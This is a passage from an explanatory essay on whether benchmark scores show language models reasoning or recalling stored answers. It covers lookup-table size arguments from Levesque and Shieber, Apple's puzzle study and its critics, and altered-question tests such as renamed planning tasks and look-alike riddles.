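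The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but convincingly answers messages in Chinese by following instructions in a book. In his reply, *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the University of Toronto computer scientist Hector Levesque asks what such a book could be like. He replaces the Chinese with arithmetic, where the possible inputs are easy to count. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each chapter has ten billion sections, and the subdivisions continue to a depth of twenty. The person can produce correct sums without adding, by using the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on down to an entry that gives the sum.

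If we count leading zeros, a ten-digit number can take 10¹⁰ values. A list of twenty can therefore take

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰

values, and Book A needs an entry for each. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the total, so a thriftier book could list each set of twenty only once. This divides the number of entries by about 20!, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and still leaves around 4 × 10¹⁸¹. A partial book wouldn't do either. With 10²⁰ entries, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 10²⁰ / 10²⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

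The complete table of sums for two ten-digit numbers has (10¹⁰)² = 10²⁰ entries. Levesque thought in 2009 that this was at the limit of what anyone could build, and it is well beyond a language model. Even a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters would have to store a hundred million sums per parameter. A parameter typically takes up 16 bits or fewer, and each sum needs about 34. Even if each parameter could hold a whole sum, the model would be full once it had stored the sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers. A model that reliably adds random pairs of ten-digit numbers without a calculator therefore can't be looking up the sums.

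It might instead be using something like Levesque's Book B, a pamphlet-sized book containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working along the columns and carrying. Levesque says that someone who memorises it has learned to add, even if they don't realise that the marks are numbers.

His Book C is a more awkward case. The person has a device that stores all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers, and consults it repeatedly to add a list of twenty such numbers, following extra instructions for the carried digits. Levesque counts this as addition too. It is column addition in base 10¹⁰, where each "digit" is a ten-digit number. But if the person had only two numbers to add and the device gave the answer in one step, Levesque would call it lookup. The stored table is the same in both cases, but with twenty numbers the person has to combine intermediate results, and doing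 so lets them answer 10²⁰⁰ questions with 10²⁰ entries.

Levesque also argues that any procedure that takes the numbers apart, uses no outside source and gives the right sum for every list is addition, however strange it looks. In 1962, for example, two mathematicians published a much faster way to multiply long numbers, and it was still multiplication. He then asks why an unrestricted conversation in Chinese should be easier to fake than a sum. One reason is that a sum has only one right answer, while a conversation often allows many acceptable replies, including vague ones like ELIZA's. Levesque's count shows that no table could serve as the book in the Chinese Room, but his further conclusion, that anyone who memorised a book that worked would understand Chinese, relies on the analogy with addition.

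### How long could a table keep talking?

Shieber accepts that Block's table is logically possible and asks whether it is physically possible. The size of a table with a reply to every message the judge might send grows exponentially with the length of the message. Ordinary English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ likely messages of n characters. If each reply takes up at least one bit, a store of S bits can cover messages of at most log₂ S characters.

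The supplement to Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns this into seconds. At five characters to a word, a word carries five bits. People speak about 200 words a minute, so speech carries 5 × 200 / 60, or about 16.7 bits a second. The longest test that a memorising machine could pass is then

T = log₂ S / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber starts with a deliberate overestimate of S. He assumes the universe is filled with storage at one bit per Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and takes the radius of the universe to be half its age in light years. This gives about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The logarithm is about 610, so the machine lasts 36.6 seconds. He then makes the assumptions more realistic.

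| Assumed store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, with time for signals to travel through the store | About 27 seconds |
| Information limited by surface area, with travel time | About 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Because T depends on a logarithm, even enormous errors in S change it little. If the universe were ten times older, T would rise by 0.6 seconds. In the 2007 paper, Shieber calculates that even if his estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the machine would run out after about 800 words, well short of an hour of conversation. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) concludes that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds", assuming only the laws of physics. That slightly overstates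 the result, because physics alone gives a limit of between 18 and 37 seconds, and the figure of 5.6 seconds also depends on an assumption about storage technology.

Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so his tapes could fit inside a human head there. Shieber replies that, according to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. This answers Block's suggestion about physics, but his argument about the concept of intelligence didn't depend on that suggestion.

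The same calculation works for a language model. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 44. On Shieber's assumptions, the model could use all its parameters to store a one-bit reply to every likely message of up to 44 characters, which is about nine words, or 2.6 seconds of speech.

Pruss (2024) would add a limit of this kind to the Turing Test by requiring the machine's memory to be within an order of magnitude of a human's. He compares Block's machine to one that stores the best move for each of 10⁴⁰ legal chess positions and doesn't think about chess at all. Under his rule, the examiner considers one internal fact, the size of the machine's memory, as well as the machine's answers.

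Block would count that as a concession. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed amending the neo-Turing Test conception so that an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that any such condition concerns internal processing, so adding one means accepting psychologism. He also found the condition ambiguous. If intelligent systems must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it. If they need only postpone it for long enough, a version of Block's machine might qualify. Shieber's figures make this very unlikely for a pure table, which can't postpone the explosion for even a minute.

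### Between a table and a procedure

Block also had in mind a version that only had to do as well as most people. It would combine a fairly small number of stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's calculation doesn't apply to this version, because it doesn't store a separate reply to every message.

McDermott gives an example of how much a trick can shrink the tree. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive tree needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give, although these branches are otherwise nearly identical. A programmer can merge them by storing the name in a labelled slot and inserting it when the judge asks. McDermott forbids this under his rule that the table be exhaustive, because he thinks that anyone who shrank the tree enough to make it practical would have to do serious research on language and knowledge.

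A program that uses the slot no longer looks up the whole conversation. It stores a pattern and fills the slot according to what the judge said. This takes very little processing, and few people would call it reasoning. But adding more slots, and rules for combining their contents, eventually produces something like Book B. Neither Levesque's count nor Shieber's shows how much of this processing a successful program does.

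A program can even succeed on every question in a huge domain by using a shortcut. Suppose the person in the Summation Room has to say only whether the sum of the twenty numbers is odd or even. There are still 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, so a table is impossible. But the answer depends only on the last digit of each number, so the person can count how many numbers end in an odd digit and ignore the other 180 digits on the page. A perfect score on random lists would rule out a table, but it would not show that the person could add.

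A system can also combine shortcuts. It might estimate the size of a sum from the leading digits, get the final digit from a stored table of single-digit sums, and guess the digits in between. It would usually fail if it had to write out the full answer, but it could do very well on a multiple-choice test where the wrong options were far from the right one. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval could cover a large domain in a similar way, since one stored pattern may work for many questions that resemble it.

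The counting argument also requires the examiner to choose questions at random from the whole domain, and the inference from that sample to the rest is statistical. People's questions cluster around familiar subjects, and a fairly small store of answers might cover many of them. The answers to a published benchmark of a few thousand questions would take up almost no room in a model with billions of parameters, so a high score doesn't rule out that the model is only looking them up.

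## What a test score can and cannot show about the process behind it

A model could get a high score on a published benchmark either by reasoning or by looking up stored answers, so the score alone gives us no reason to prefer either explanation. A score is evidence about the process only when we would expect reasoning and lookup to produce different scores, and the larger the expected difference, the stronger the evidence.

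### Comparing explanations by what they predict

Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio. Let H₁ and H₂ be two hypotheses about how a model produces its answers, and let D be the result of a test. The ratio is

P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)

where P(D | H₁) is the probability of that result if H₁ is true. A ratio above 1 favours H₁, and a ratio below 1 favours H₂.

Take an invented example. A tester alters ten well-known problems, so that the answer to the original is usually wrong. A reasoner would pass each altered problem with a probability of 0.9, because even good reasoners slip. A crude memoriser, which repeats the answer to the original, would pass with a probability of 0.3, because a few of the alterations happen to leave the answer unchanged. The model passes eight of the ten. If the problems are independent and each has a pass probability p, the chance of this result is

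P(8 of 10) = 45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)²

where 45 is the number of ways to choose the eight passes. This gives about 0.194 for the reasoner and 0.0014 for the memoriser. In the ratio the 45 cancels:

(0.9 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.1 / 0.7)² ≈ 134

The result is therefore about 134 times more likely if the model is a reasoner than if it is a memoriser. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply this likelihood ratio by the odds before the test to get the odds after it. Someone who had thought memorisation a thousand times more likely than reasoning should still think it about seven times more likely.

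A third hypothesis is that the model relies on shortcuts, such as subtracting whenever a problem contains the word "left". If these work on most of the altered problems, so that the model passes each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of eight passes is about 0.302. The shortcuts then fit the result slightly better than the reasoner does, by about 1.6 to 1. The figure of 134 to 1 is still correct, but it only compares the reasoner with the crude memoriser. A test can distinguish between hypotheses only if they predict different results, and this one hardly separates a reasoner from a good set of shortcuts.

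More problems of the same kind may not help. If the model passed 80 out of 100, that score would be about 85 times as likely from the shortcuts as from the reasoner, but only because we assumed that a reasoner passes 90% of the time, which the definition of reasoning doesn't require. A slightly more careless reasoner would pass 80%, as the shortcuts do, and then no number of similar problems could distinguish them.

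Different problems might distinguish the reasoner from the shortcuts. One is the earlier question of how many apples there were if the children have eaten 47 and 36 are left, where the shortcut gives 11 and the right answer is 83. If the shortcuts pass problems like this with a probability of only 0.1, and the reasoner still passes with 0.9, then eight passes out of ten favour the reasoner by 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1. Wrong answers are also evidence of the method used. A model that answers 11 has probably subtracted, while one that answers 73 has probably added and forgotten to carry. But this test excludes only shortcuts that fail on such problems. Block's machine, which has every sensible reply on tape, would pass it, so we have to rule that machine out on grounds of size.

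Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term "equifinality" from the behavioural sciences for cases where different processes reach the same outcome. In one of their examples, from robotics, researchers compared controllers that had learned to walk by trial and reward with a simple oscillator, which repeats its movements without using sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the oscillator's performance did not change. The benchmark scores had not revealed this difference, because the usual tests did not include unreliable sensors.

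### Why a failure is ambiguous too

Failures can also be hard to interpret, since a system may fail a test of an ability it has. Linguists have long distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired person who garbles a sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar of their language. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that a difference in performance needn't reflect a difference in competence, especially when the test places different constraints on the people and the machines.

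The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf made a similar argument about language models in 2024, that a test may make demands unrelated to the skill it is meant to measure. For example, a model asked whether a sentence is grammatical must handle questions about sentences as well as grammar to answer correctly. A researcher could instead compare the probabilities the model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. A model may do well on the second test and badly on the first.

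People also fail altered problems. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer two, although they know that Noah built the ark. This suggests that they answered from memory without checking the name, but it doesn't show that they can't reason. A model's mistake on an altered question could likewise show that it relied on recall that time, without showing what it can do at other times. Before drawing a larger conclusion, a tester would want to know how many people make the same mistake.

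A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a skill only if a model with the skill would probably have passed. But someone could blame any failure on some other demand of the test, and a claim that the model has the skill predicts nothing if it is compatible with every result. This explanation carries little weight unless the person offering it identifies the demand that interfered and predicts that the model will succeed once the tester removes it.

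### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, six Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. They first tested the models on competition mathematics, but the scores were hard to interpret. When both kinds of model were given the same number of tokens, reasoning models beat ordinary models by a wider margin on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, than on the 2024 one. The 2025 problems might have required more reasoning, or the models might have seen fewer of them in training. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the newer problems were easier, yet the models did worse.

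The researchers turned to four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
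- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the stacking task that Kambhampati's group had used.

A program simulated each solution, and one illegal move counted as failure. The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

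On small puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, which takes 255. It failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and could make a mistake as early as the fourth. The reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, until they approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed. After that the traces became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

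In a further experiment, the researchers put a procedure for solving the puzzle into the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less computation than discovering one, but the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. At least for the Tower of Hanoi, this is evidence against the idea that the models failed because they lacked a method. It fits better with the idea that they already knew the method, which is in many textbooks, but couldn't carry it out for long enough.

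Farajtabar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping because it is less familiar, but that version is weaker evidence. They supplied a general search procedure that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to find the solution.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

The first well-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. He estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write. At that rate, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910). He also cited a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

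This defence identifies the demand that got in the way, as it should, but the numbers don't support it well. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most of the collapses come well before the token limit, and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have. In their revised paper, Farajtabar and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move before the stop.

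Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the defence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. This removed the need for a long answer, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They made only ten attempts at each size, with one model, so the exact point of failure is uncertain. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the pair struggled from four disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

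Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, but says that he could not afford enough trials for reliable statistics. The full solution has 32,767 moves, so the models clearly had the method in some form. However, the program is a standard exercise in programming courses. A model that had memorised it would pass as easily as one that had worked it out, so we can't use this test to distinguish between them.

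Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much stronger. Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, and these have no solution. The revised paper omits them and notes that the models were already failing with three pairs.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. With four places, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, and since each actor always has their own agent nearby, no crossing breaks the rules. The solution repeats this simple routine for 197 crossings. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work and it has to search for one. Its success with 100 pairs shows that length alone didn't make it fail, but is little evidence about its ability to search.

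The original models could make a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a few in River Crossing, and there are at least two explanations for this. Farajtabar and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer of the larger River Crossing puzzles because the web contains few examples, which would fit with approximate retrieval. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine, while other puzzles require the solver to choose among many possibilities, which would make them harder for a reasoner too. Since both explanations predict the same pattern, it gives little reason to choose between them.

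### Small mistakes in long answers

Many readers took the sudden fall in the scores to show that the models had never understood the puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, turn this into a hypothesis: genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as problems grow, while pattern matching should collapse abruptly. But a formula in their own paper undermines it. If a solver makes each move correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes L moves with probability pᴸ. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles L. A solver that gets 99% of its moves right would do as follows.

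| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The solver is equally good at every move, yet its score drops sharply when just a few disks are added. A sharp drop in this puzzle is therefore no evidence against reasoning.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to s:

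H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" argues that the models in Apple's study failed at execution, meaning carrying out a plan, rather than at reasoning. To test execution by itself, the paper gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked them to add its number to a running total. The models needed no plan of their own and no outside knowledge. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without a reasoning trace, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

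The error rate also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the model then made more mistakes. Reasoning models mostly did not show this effect, and they could carry out many more steps in one turn, with more than 2,100 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Accumulating slips probably explain some of Apple's results but not all of them. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks 95% of the time, then at the same error rate per move it should have solved eight disks about 66% of the time. It almost never did, so it must have become less accurate per move on larger puzzles. Earlier mistakes are unlikely to have caused this drop, since reasoning models seem to resist their effect. Apple also found that the model sometimes failed before the fiftieth move with 12 disks, though it got past the hundredth with ten.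 That would be odd for a solver applying one method with one error rate, though individual attempts vary a great deal.

More recent papers disagree about the general cause. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes failures to small errors that build up over many simple steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes them to short-sighted early choices, from which a model that goes one step at a time rarely recovers, and reports that making the model look ahead helps considerably. This second explanation may well be right for puzzles that require search, but it explains less about the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contains the method, because the model then has no choices to make.

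Part of the disagreement is about words. Sinha and colleagues deny that failures of execution show an inability to reason, but they define a reasoning task as one that requires both planning and execution. Someone who wrote out 255 moves without a board would probably make a mistake, and we wouldn't conclude that they had misunderstood the puzzle. But we might doubt their understanding if they never noticed the mistake. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory has published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

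### Do newer models have the same fault?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". The Quanta essay gives no test results to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. His claim may be true, but his employer makes the models, and there seems to be no published independent re-run of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

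Independent tests found the same pattern in models newer than those Apple tested, though slightly older than the latest ones. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on a set of logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. On ten puzzles, GPT-5 solved every instance at the easiest level, and on nine of the ten it solved none at the hardest. On five it also wrote clearly less at the hardest level than at the level below. On Galaxies, for example, its average output fell from about 17,800 tokens to 5,400.

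In Solo, a puzzle from the same set, GPT-5 solved none of the five instances at the second level, but all five at the third and four of the five at the fourth. It almost certainly had the ability to solve the easier ones, so something else must have caused those failures, and the score doesn't show what.

Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, and again the scores fell steeply as the puzzles grew. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% correct, but failed at a Tower of Hanoi level that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. The details need some caution because the preprint gives sizes for several models whose developers have never published those figures.

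*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on solving mazes from pictures, and GPT-5.5 came top. It solved 96% with a medium amount of reasoning but only 15% with reasoning switched off, so the written steps evidently help a great deal. Even so, the paper argues that high accuracy on mazes does not imply visual planning. A model could, for instance, convert the picture into a grid of symbols and then search the grid in text. This would be a good way to solve a maze, but a different process from planning a route by looking at the picture.

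Re-running Apple's experiments would show whether GPT-5.5's accuracy still collapses at eight disks. Success would be harder to interpret now than in June 2025, because the puzzles and the criticism have been public since then, and developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. Kambhampati thinks that Apple's experiments exposed what he calls the inference horizon, the point beyond which a model can no longer follow steps as it learned to in training, and that newer models have extended this horizon without learning the algorithm. A perfect score at ten disks would therefore be consistent with both his view and Bubeck's. To decide between them, a tester would have to check whether the model still succeeds on puzzles much larger than any in its training, or when the rules change.

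## Tests that alter a familiar question

An altered-question test takes a problem that a model has probably met in training, changes it in a controlled way, and compares the model's scores on the two versions. Ideally, the change makes any stored answer useless but keeps the reasoning equally hard. A model that reasons would do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on recall would do worse on the new one. In practice, nearly every change also makes the problem harder in some other way.

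Researchers have tried changing a problem's names, its numbers or facts, its answer, and its rules.

### New names for the same blocks

Researchers usually write planning problems in a formal language called PDDL, which defines each available action's conditions and effects. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, give a small example from Blocks World. Blocks a, b and c are on the table, and the goal is to have a on b. The description lists facts such as (on-table a) and (clear b), and the solution is the single action stack(a, b). If a tester replaces every name with a meaningless one, the facts might become (qev a) and (mip b), and the solution dorf(a, b). The new description also defines dorf, so it still contains everything a solver needs.

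A conventional planning program handles both versions identically because it uses names only as labels. Someone reasoning from the stated conditions and effects could in principle do the same. But a model that relies on approximate retrieval, assembling its plans from remembered text about stacking blocks, should score much lower when the word "stack" is gone, because it has little relevant text to draw on.

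Kambhampati's group tried this on GPT-4 in 2023, after it had solved about 30% of ordinary Blocks World problems. Kambhampati wrote in a Communications of the ACM post that its performance "plummeted precipitously" with the new names, and he saw nothing in the results to suggest that GPT-4 could plan.

Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since extended to models from 2026, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were hard, with up to 477 blocks in Blocks World, compared with at most five in PlanBench, the benchmark that Kambhampati's group created. In a second version of the tasks, they replaced every action, object and property name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

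| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

Approximate retrieval predicts GPT-4.1's results but not Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini lost only 6% of the tasks it had solved and almost matched Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks.

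Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognised the original problem behind the random strings, such as Blocks World or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A defender of retrieval could argue that it then drew on what it remembered about these problems. But it recognised only four of the eight kinds of problem, and the new names lowered its total by seven tasks in each group, from 104 solved to 97 on the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it never did. Recognising the problem therefore made no visible difference to how well it coped with the new names.

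The traces also show that Gemini often solved Blocks World tasks by putting every block on the table and then building the target arrangement. This is a well-known method, and Gemini very likely learned it from its training data. In that sense the model recalled a procedure, as a pupil recalls the method for long multiplication, but it still had to work out which block to move next in an arrangement it had never seen.

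Recall may explain some of the models' losses on the renamed tasks. Difficulty in reading may explain others, because even a person who reasons well would make more mistakes following a recipe if every noun and verb were a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Small differences may also be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of the 45 Blocks World tasks with random names and only 35 with the original ones.

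Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocks World tasks with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and property names replaced. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The shortest solution to each task stayed the same, so the researchers attribute the whole fall to how readable the vocabulary was. That seems broadly right, though with only 40 tasks the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Their marking may also have exaggerated it. An action counted as wrong if its name did not belong to the renamed version, so a model that found the right move but still wrote "stack" would have failed.

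In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) turned Blocks World into a formally equivalent problem about paths through a graph, removing the blocks as well as their names. They report that reasoning models clearly outperformed LAMA, a widely used planning program, on complex Blocks World tasks with several goals. They found evidence for two explanations. One is that the models carry out an algorithm step by step in their traces, which would be reasoning in the ordinary sense. The other is that they represent the whole graph internally as a kind of map, which could make much of the step-by-step search unnecessary.

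### Different numbers and invented facts

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves its words readable. In 2024 a group that included Mehrdad Farajtabar, one of the researchers behind Apple's puzzle study, published GSM-Symbolic, which turned school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark into 100 templates with blanks for the names and numbers. For example, a problem in which a basket holds 83 apples and children eat 47 might become one with 91 apples, of which they eat 58. A pupil who can subtract should find both versions about equally easy, but a model that has memorised the published problem should do best on the original.

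Models did worse on the new versions. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) puts the largest drop at 65%. But *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) points out that adding irrelevant details lowered performance more than changing the numbers did. Irrelevant details test a different skill, the ability to tell what to ignore. A child, or a model that had never seen the original problem, could fail for lack of that skill.

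*MemoReason* applies the same idea to longer texts. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They produced ten fictitious versions of every text, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version consistent. One sample sentence reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead. A fictitious version could change these numbers to seventeen, eleven and six, but not to seventeen, eleven and five.

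Suppose the question is what share of the casualties survived. A model that works out the answer from the new passage should give eleven seventeenths, while one that recognises the story and recalls the real event should give nine fourteenths. The researchers call the second possibility the strong parametric shortcut hypothesis, and they could test it directly by checking whether the wrong answers matched the real facts.

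All nine models scored between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions of the reasoning questions whose answers had changed. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to these questions were the remembered fact. Over all the questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model tested, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%.

A model can do worse on invented facts even if it isn't reciting the real ones, perhaps because memory gives it another way to get the answer right. A student who reads a passage about the Moon landings can notice that a date they calculated looks wrong, because they already know when the landings took place. They can't do this for an invented space programme, even though they reason the same way about both.

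Unfamiliar names may also be harder to keep track of. Some of the benchmark's questions only require finding an answer stated in the passage. All nine models also did worse on the questions of this kind whose answers the replacement had changed, six of them by a statistically significant amount. Part of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, lost 3.1 points on these questions, which could be chance, compared with 7.8 points on the reasoning questions.

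A further experiment suggests that memory also interferes. When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers in each passage, accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, and then partly recovered. If unfamiliar names were the only difficulty, accuracy should have been lowest when everything was unfamiliar. A half-altered passage contains false claims about real things, and the facts the model has stored about them may then compete with the text.

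More reasoning did not remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, lost 3.1 points on the fictitious versions at its lowest setting and 4.4 at its highest, though the difference between the two settings may be due to chance.

### A familiar question with a different answer

A tester can also change a well-known question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, which reveals when a model is relying on recall. *The Riddle Riddle* uses 30 pairs of questions built this way. In one genuine riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg remains in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left. A model recalling the original riddle would still answer that the last person took the basket, while a model reasoning from the words of the question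 would subtract five from six.

The nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6% and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 43.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. Searching for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on the look-alikes.

The researchers also tested how well the models remembered the genuine riddles by supplying the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of them almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to answer the look-alike correctly. This is stronger evidence of recall than the scores alone, because general difficulty with the look-alikes would not explain why models did worst on those based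 on the riddles they remembered best. But Gemini remembered as many riddles as Claude and was seldom misled by them, so a model can remember a riddle's answer without giving it for the look-alike.

People showed the opposite pattern. The researchers gave 100 adults six questions each, and the adults answered 80.5% of the look-alikes correctly but only 50.5% of the genuine riddles. The comparison slightly favours people, because the researchers discarded the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle and could have been misled by a remembered answer. People who had known the riddles since childhood might have made more of the models' mistakes, since most people miss the wrong name in the question about Moses and the ark.

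Another explanation is that the models interpreted the questions charitably. "How is this possible?" is an odd thing to ask about six minus five, so a helpful listener might assume that the speaker had misquoted a riddle and answer the one they meant. The paper argues that it makes no difference whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference, because in either case the models did not check what the question required. This seems too quick, because a listener who notices the change and answers the intended riddle anyway has checked the question. A one-sentence answer will not always show whether they did.

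The models also had little room to reconsider, because the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. According to the paper, no model used an extended reasoning mode. However, it mentions switching that mode off only for Qwen3.5 and says the other models were left at their default settings. If some of them reasoned by default, that could explain part of the difference between the models. Either way, the results mainly concern quick answers.

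Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, did the same with logic puzzles and let the models write out their reasoning. They made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by altering the conditions or numbers, often so that the new puzzle was trivial. They also revised any variant for which a model found an unintended but valid answer, which removed some of the ambiguity. The best commercial models of the time, released between October 2024 and May 2025, were almost perfect on the original puzzles but much worse on the variants, and worse than people. They typically erred by confidently giving the standard solution when it no longer fitted. Prompting the models to reason in a more structured way raised their scores but didn't close the gap.

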